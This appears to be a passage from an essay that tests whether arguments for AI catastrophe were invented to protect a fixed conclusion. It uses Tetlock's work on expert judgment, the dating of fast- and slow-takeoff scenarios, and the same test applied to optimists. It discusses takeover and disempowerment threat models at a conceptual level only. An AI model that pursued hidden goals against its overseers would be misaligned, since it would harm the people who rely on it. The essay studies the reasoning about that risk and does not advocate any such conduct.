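Any of these defences can be correct, and Tetlock warned against treating them all as excuses. But experts who were initially more confident used them more. Those who relied on them heavily tended to stay confident after a failure, while the others tended to become less confident. His later chapter, *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* (2002), reports that overconfidence and clinging to beliefs were strongest among experts who preferred simple explanations and definite answers.

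*Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's review of Tetlock's book, notes that experts often asked for credit when their own predictions had nearly come true, but almost none gave other people the same credit. This could serve as a practical test, by which a pessimist who says that the jump in AI ability is still to come should be equally patient with an optimist who says that reliable methods of control are still to come.

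Some of Tetlock's experts also said they had made the right mistake, because it is better to be safe than sorry. People often say something similar about AI. Caution is a good reason to prepare for a danger that has a 5% chance of happening, but it isn't a reason to say the chance is 50%.

Tetlock's work makes it plausible that AI researchers devised the later arguments to save their conclusion, since experts in another field commonly did the same with theirs. It can't show that any particular researcher did so.

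### The same verdict on different machines

Collier has the most specific evidence against Yudkowsky, which is that he reached the same verdict on hand-coded AI in 2006 as on trained AI in 2025. For years he also doubted that neural networks, which his 2025 book is about, would achieve much. (He has since admitted that this was a mistake.)

His defenders can answer that his conclusion never depended on such details. If most possible goals are bad for people and nobody knows how to give an AI a good one, it may not matter much whether programmers write the AI or train it.

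But Collier sees one way the new material might matter. Today's models learn from human writing, which contains human values and ways of thinking, and a hand-coded AI would have had no such start. Someone could reasonably decide that this doesn't help enough, but it is harder to see why it shouldn't change their confidence in the conclusion at all.

Someone who had fixed the conclusion in advance would almost certainly have kept it when the technology changed, while someone reasoning honestly from the general argument would have had perhaps a 50% chance of keeping it. On those figures, keeping the conclusion is about twice as likely if it was fixed in advance, which is a reason to look further but far from proof.

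Collier's history also includes evidence against this accusation. Yudkowsky founded his institute in 2000 to *build* a superintelligence, and only later came to think that doing so would be disastrous. So the simplest version of the accusation, that he began with the conclusion that AI would kill everyone, is false. He could still have become unwilling to change his mind again after that, as converts sometimes do.

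### How a belief can select its believers

The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn makes a broader charge in "On Those Undefeatable Arguments for AI Doom". Gyges, in *Against Doom & Pause AI* (2026), summarizes it as the claim that people believe in inevitable doom more because the idea is compelling than because any particular argument convinced them. Gyges also takes from the essay the point that having many arguments is not a merit in itself.

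Gyges adds that the pessimists apparently haven't changed their opinions even though the facts have changed. Before 2022, people often worried about an AI improving itself in somebody's basement. Modern AI needs too much electricity and too many chips even to be trained in a basement, and perhaps five companies do all the leading work. Gyges argues that anyone who worried about basements should therefore be less worried now, and infers from the pessimists' unchanged opinions that their position isn't based on evidence.

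Gyges is right that this news should have reassured people who feared an AI built in a basement. But the inference depends on treating all pessimists as if they held the same views. Shlegeris did become less worried when he changed his mind about takeoff, and Christiano's account of a slow disaster never involved a basement. Others may have been reassured about basements while learning of another reason to worry.

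A belief can also persist in a group without anyone in it choosing the conclusion first. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) quotes Philip Trammell's explanation. People hear a first round of arguments for an unusual claim. Those who aren't convinced leave, and those who are interested raise objections and hear a second round, and so on. If the case has five rounds and 30% of the remaining listeners leave at random after each, about 168 out of 1,000 people reach the end, and they all believe the claim.

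These people can truthfully say that nearly everybody who knows all the arguments agrees with them, and that everyone who got past any particular sceptic's objection thinks it is mistaken. Both statements would be true even if the claim were false. Trammell thinks that most people chosen at random would not be convinced if they had to listen to every round.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study came fairly close to that experiment. Its sceptics hardly changed their estimates after weeks of reading and debate, which is roughly what Trammell would predict. However, the institute had chosen them because they were sceptical, and a random group might have changed its estimates more.

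In an exchange that Noosphere89 reproduces, 1a3orn compares the process to scams whose absurd opening message puts off everyone but the most trusting. A belief system with a weak early step would lose its critics there, leaving few to attack the later steps. 1a3orn thinks belief systems can develop this structure whether or not their members intend it.

Raemon, who had been cautious about complicated arguments for AI risk for years, replied that reading the critics had helped to convince him. He thought that even Hanson and others who wrote replies had missed the main points. But Trammell's process would produce some poor replies anyway, because someone who left the debate after the first round will usually be bad at answering the fifth. Noosphere89 accepted that poor replies are some evidence for a claim, but thought that this kind of selection severely limits how much anyone can learn from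 arguments.

### When did people first describe a slow disaster?

If writers devised the arguments about slow disasters to replace the one about fast takeoff, those arguments should have appeared only after people began to lose confidence in fast takeoff, and should have come mainly from people who used to believe in it.

In outline, the slow version is about a century older than the fast one. In 1863 the future novelist Samuel Butler wrote to a New Zealand newspaper that machines were gaining ground on people daily and that people were becoming more subservient to them, though he may have been half joking. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy, writing in *Wired*, quoted a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, about people drifting into such dependence on machines that turning them off would amount to suicide. In Critch's Production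 Web, people end up in much the same position.

Hanson was already disputing fast takeoff within the field in 2008. Christiano published the blog post "Three impacts of machine intelligence" in 2014, the year *Superintelligence* came out. One of the impacts was that human values would no longer be the only thing shaping the future, which is close to the first mechanism in his essay five years later. He offered a different picture from Bostrom's when *Superintelligence* was still new, so it is hard to describe him as retreating from Bostrom's view.

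The detailed versions did come later. In February 2019, Adamczewski found that nobody had set out the case for catastrophe without a jump in AI capabilities in much detail. Christiano described his two mechanisms the following month, and Critch and Carlsmith published their arguments in 2021. In 2022, Grace presented an intelligence explosion and a gradual accumulation of power as alternatives within one standard argument. "Gradual Disempowerment" followed in 2025.

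So writers worked out the slow-takeoff argument in more detail while the fast one was losing support, as we would expect if the accusation were true. An innocent explanation is that people work out the details of a scenario once they start to think it will happen. The field's membership may also have changed, which could change its arguments without any member swapping one argument for another. Somebody who worried in 2010 about people becoming dependent on machines might not have counted as an AI safety researcher then, but would now.

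Kokotajlo and Yudkowsky look more like people who replaced an argument. Kokotajlo gave up his argument about a hoarded lead and adopted a version of Christiano's scenario with many AI systems. Christiano had published that scenario before Kokotajlo published the argument he later withdrew, so Kokotajlo didn't invent it to fill the gap. He also announced the mistake himself, which a clever arguer would have had no reason to do.

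The dates give more reason to suspect Yudkowsky. In 2008 he treated the shape of takeoff as a reason for more or less worry, but in 2021, after many colleagues had come to expect gradual progress, he didn't. He had written about how hard it is to specify what people value by 2007, when he still expected a very fast takeoff, so he can't have devised that part of the argument to save the conclusion. The claim that years of practice on weaker systems wouldn't be enough seems to be new, and it is the part for which he and Soares give the least convincing reasons.

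*Varieties of Doom* suggests that the conclusion itself has been changing. It says "doom" refers to several outcomes, some better than death and some worse, and accuses people of switching between them, perhaps without realizing it, which makes them seem to agree more than they do. This fits Adamczewski's 2019 finding that authors who no longer assumed a jump often predicted something vaguer than extinction. The ambiguity is a good reason to ask each author which outcome they mean. But if Christiano and Yudkowsky use "doom" for different outcomes, that doesn't show that either of them chose his conclusion first.

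### When the origin of an argument matters

The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accepted the ring because it explained their experimental results, however Kekulé had thought of it. Rejecting a claim only because of where it came from is a mistake philosophers call the genetic fallacy.

Yudkowsky gave a similar warning in *The Bottom Line*. He meant its parable as a caution about one's own thinking, and noted that "my opponent is a clever arguer" is itself a clever argument. Even the cleverest arguer in the world may cite good evidence, such as pointing out that the Sun is shining to show that it is probably daytime.

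In *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent*, the writer, who has thought about the problem since 2008, considers the arguments they have seen on both sides bad, but still thinks the pessimists' conclusion is probably true. That fits 1a3orn's account, because the writer still holds the belief after judging those arguments bad. It also fits a person who has found a better argument. The writer's state of mind doesn't show which explanation is right, so a reader would have to examine the better argument, if there is one.

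The origin of an argument does matter when readers can't check the argument themselves. A patient who can't repeat a drug trial sensibly asks who paid for it. Most people can't judge whether an AI's hidden goals would survive further training, so they rely on an expert's estimate, and it matters whether different evidence would have led the expert to a lower one. One commenter on *The Bottom Line* suggested considering the author's past accuracy and incentives, and checking a few points for omitted contrary evidence. Another pointed out that a proof a computer can verify is valid even if a clever arguer wrote it, though hardly any argument about AI catastrophe takes that form.

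An argument's origin also matters when someone has tried many arguments and kept only the successful ones, as with the ten signs on the boxes. A list of a dozen routes to catastrophe is more convincing if its author considered fifteen than if they considered two hundred. Authors rarely say how many routes they rejected, so Kokotajlo's published retraction is useful partly because it records one.

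### The same test for optimists

Doubts about motive apply to both sides. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* includes the objections that people invent AI doom because they need something like a god or a demon, and that the idea spreads because it makes a good story. But someone might also want to believe AI is safe because she owns shares in an AI company, or because she wants her children to survive to adulthood.

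An optimist would make the same mistake by saying that AI is no danger because it is far off, and then, as it gets closer, that it is no danger because it will be easy to control. Clear examples of one person doing this are rare, but Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, comes fairly close. In early 2024 he expected human-level AI to take at least a decade and probably much longer. By that autumn he was talking about several years, if not a decade, and he was no more worried than before.

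But LeCun's main reason for expecting safety predates this change. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Scientific American* that AI would have no urge to dominate anyone, because it never had to evolve a survival instinct. Whether or not that is right, he didn't invent it when his predicted dates changed. If the older date of Christiano's argument counts in Christiano's favour, the same must apply to LeCun.

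Shah's reasons changed more, since he remained optimistic but for a different main reason. A suspicious reader could say he found a new premise for an old conclusion, as critics say of the pessimists, though he still ranked the earlier reason second.

Deep Dish's *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom* is a smaller case. The blogger received hundreds of responses after explaining why they were no longer an "AI doomer". They then changed their mind about one part of their argument and defended another more strongly. If the part they changed their mind about had supported their optimism, they should now be slightly less optimistic, unless the comments also gave them a new reason to be optimistic.

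Other optimists, like Narayanan and Kapoor, have said what would count against their views. Gyges tried to choose arguments that don't overlap, and says the case for doom would become considerably stronger if any one of them proved wrong. Gyges considers the energy argument the weakest, because future computers or algorithms might need far less energy. People would then have to worry about AI growing very quickly. If such computers or algorithms appear, readers can check whether Gyges becomes more worried.

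The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study could take a stricter test. Much of their confidence about this century seems to come from thinking that powerful AI is a long way off. They didn't expect AI to become the main force shaping the future until 2450. They put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 0.1%, but gave a 30% chance of a very bad outcome, not necessarily an existential one, within a thousand years.

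Suppose existential catastrophe accounts for a third of that 30%, and nearly all the danger comes around the time AI replaces people as the main force. A sceptic who moved that date from 2450 to 2050 should then raise her estimate of existential catastrophe this century from 0.1% to nearly 10%. If she left it at 0.1%, she would need a new reason for thinking that AI is safe, and a pessimist could fairly ask whether she had thought of that reason before she moved the date.
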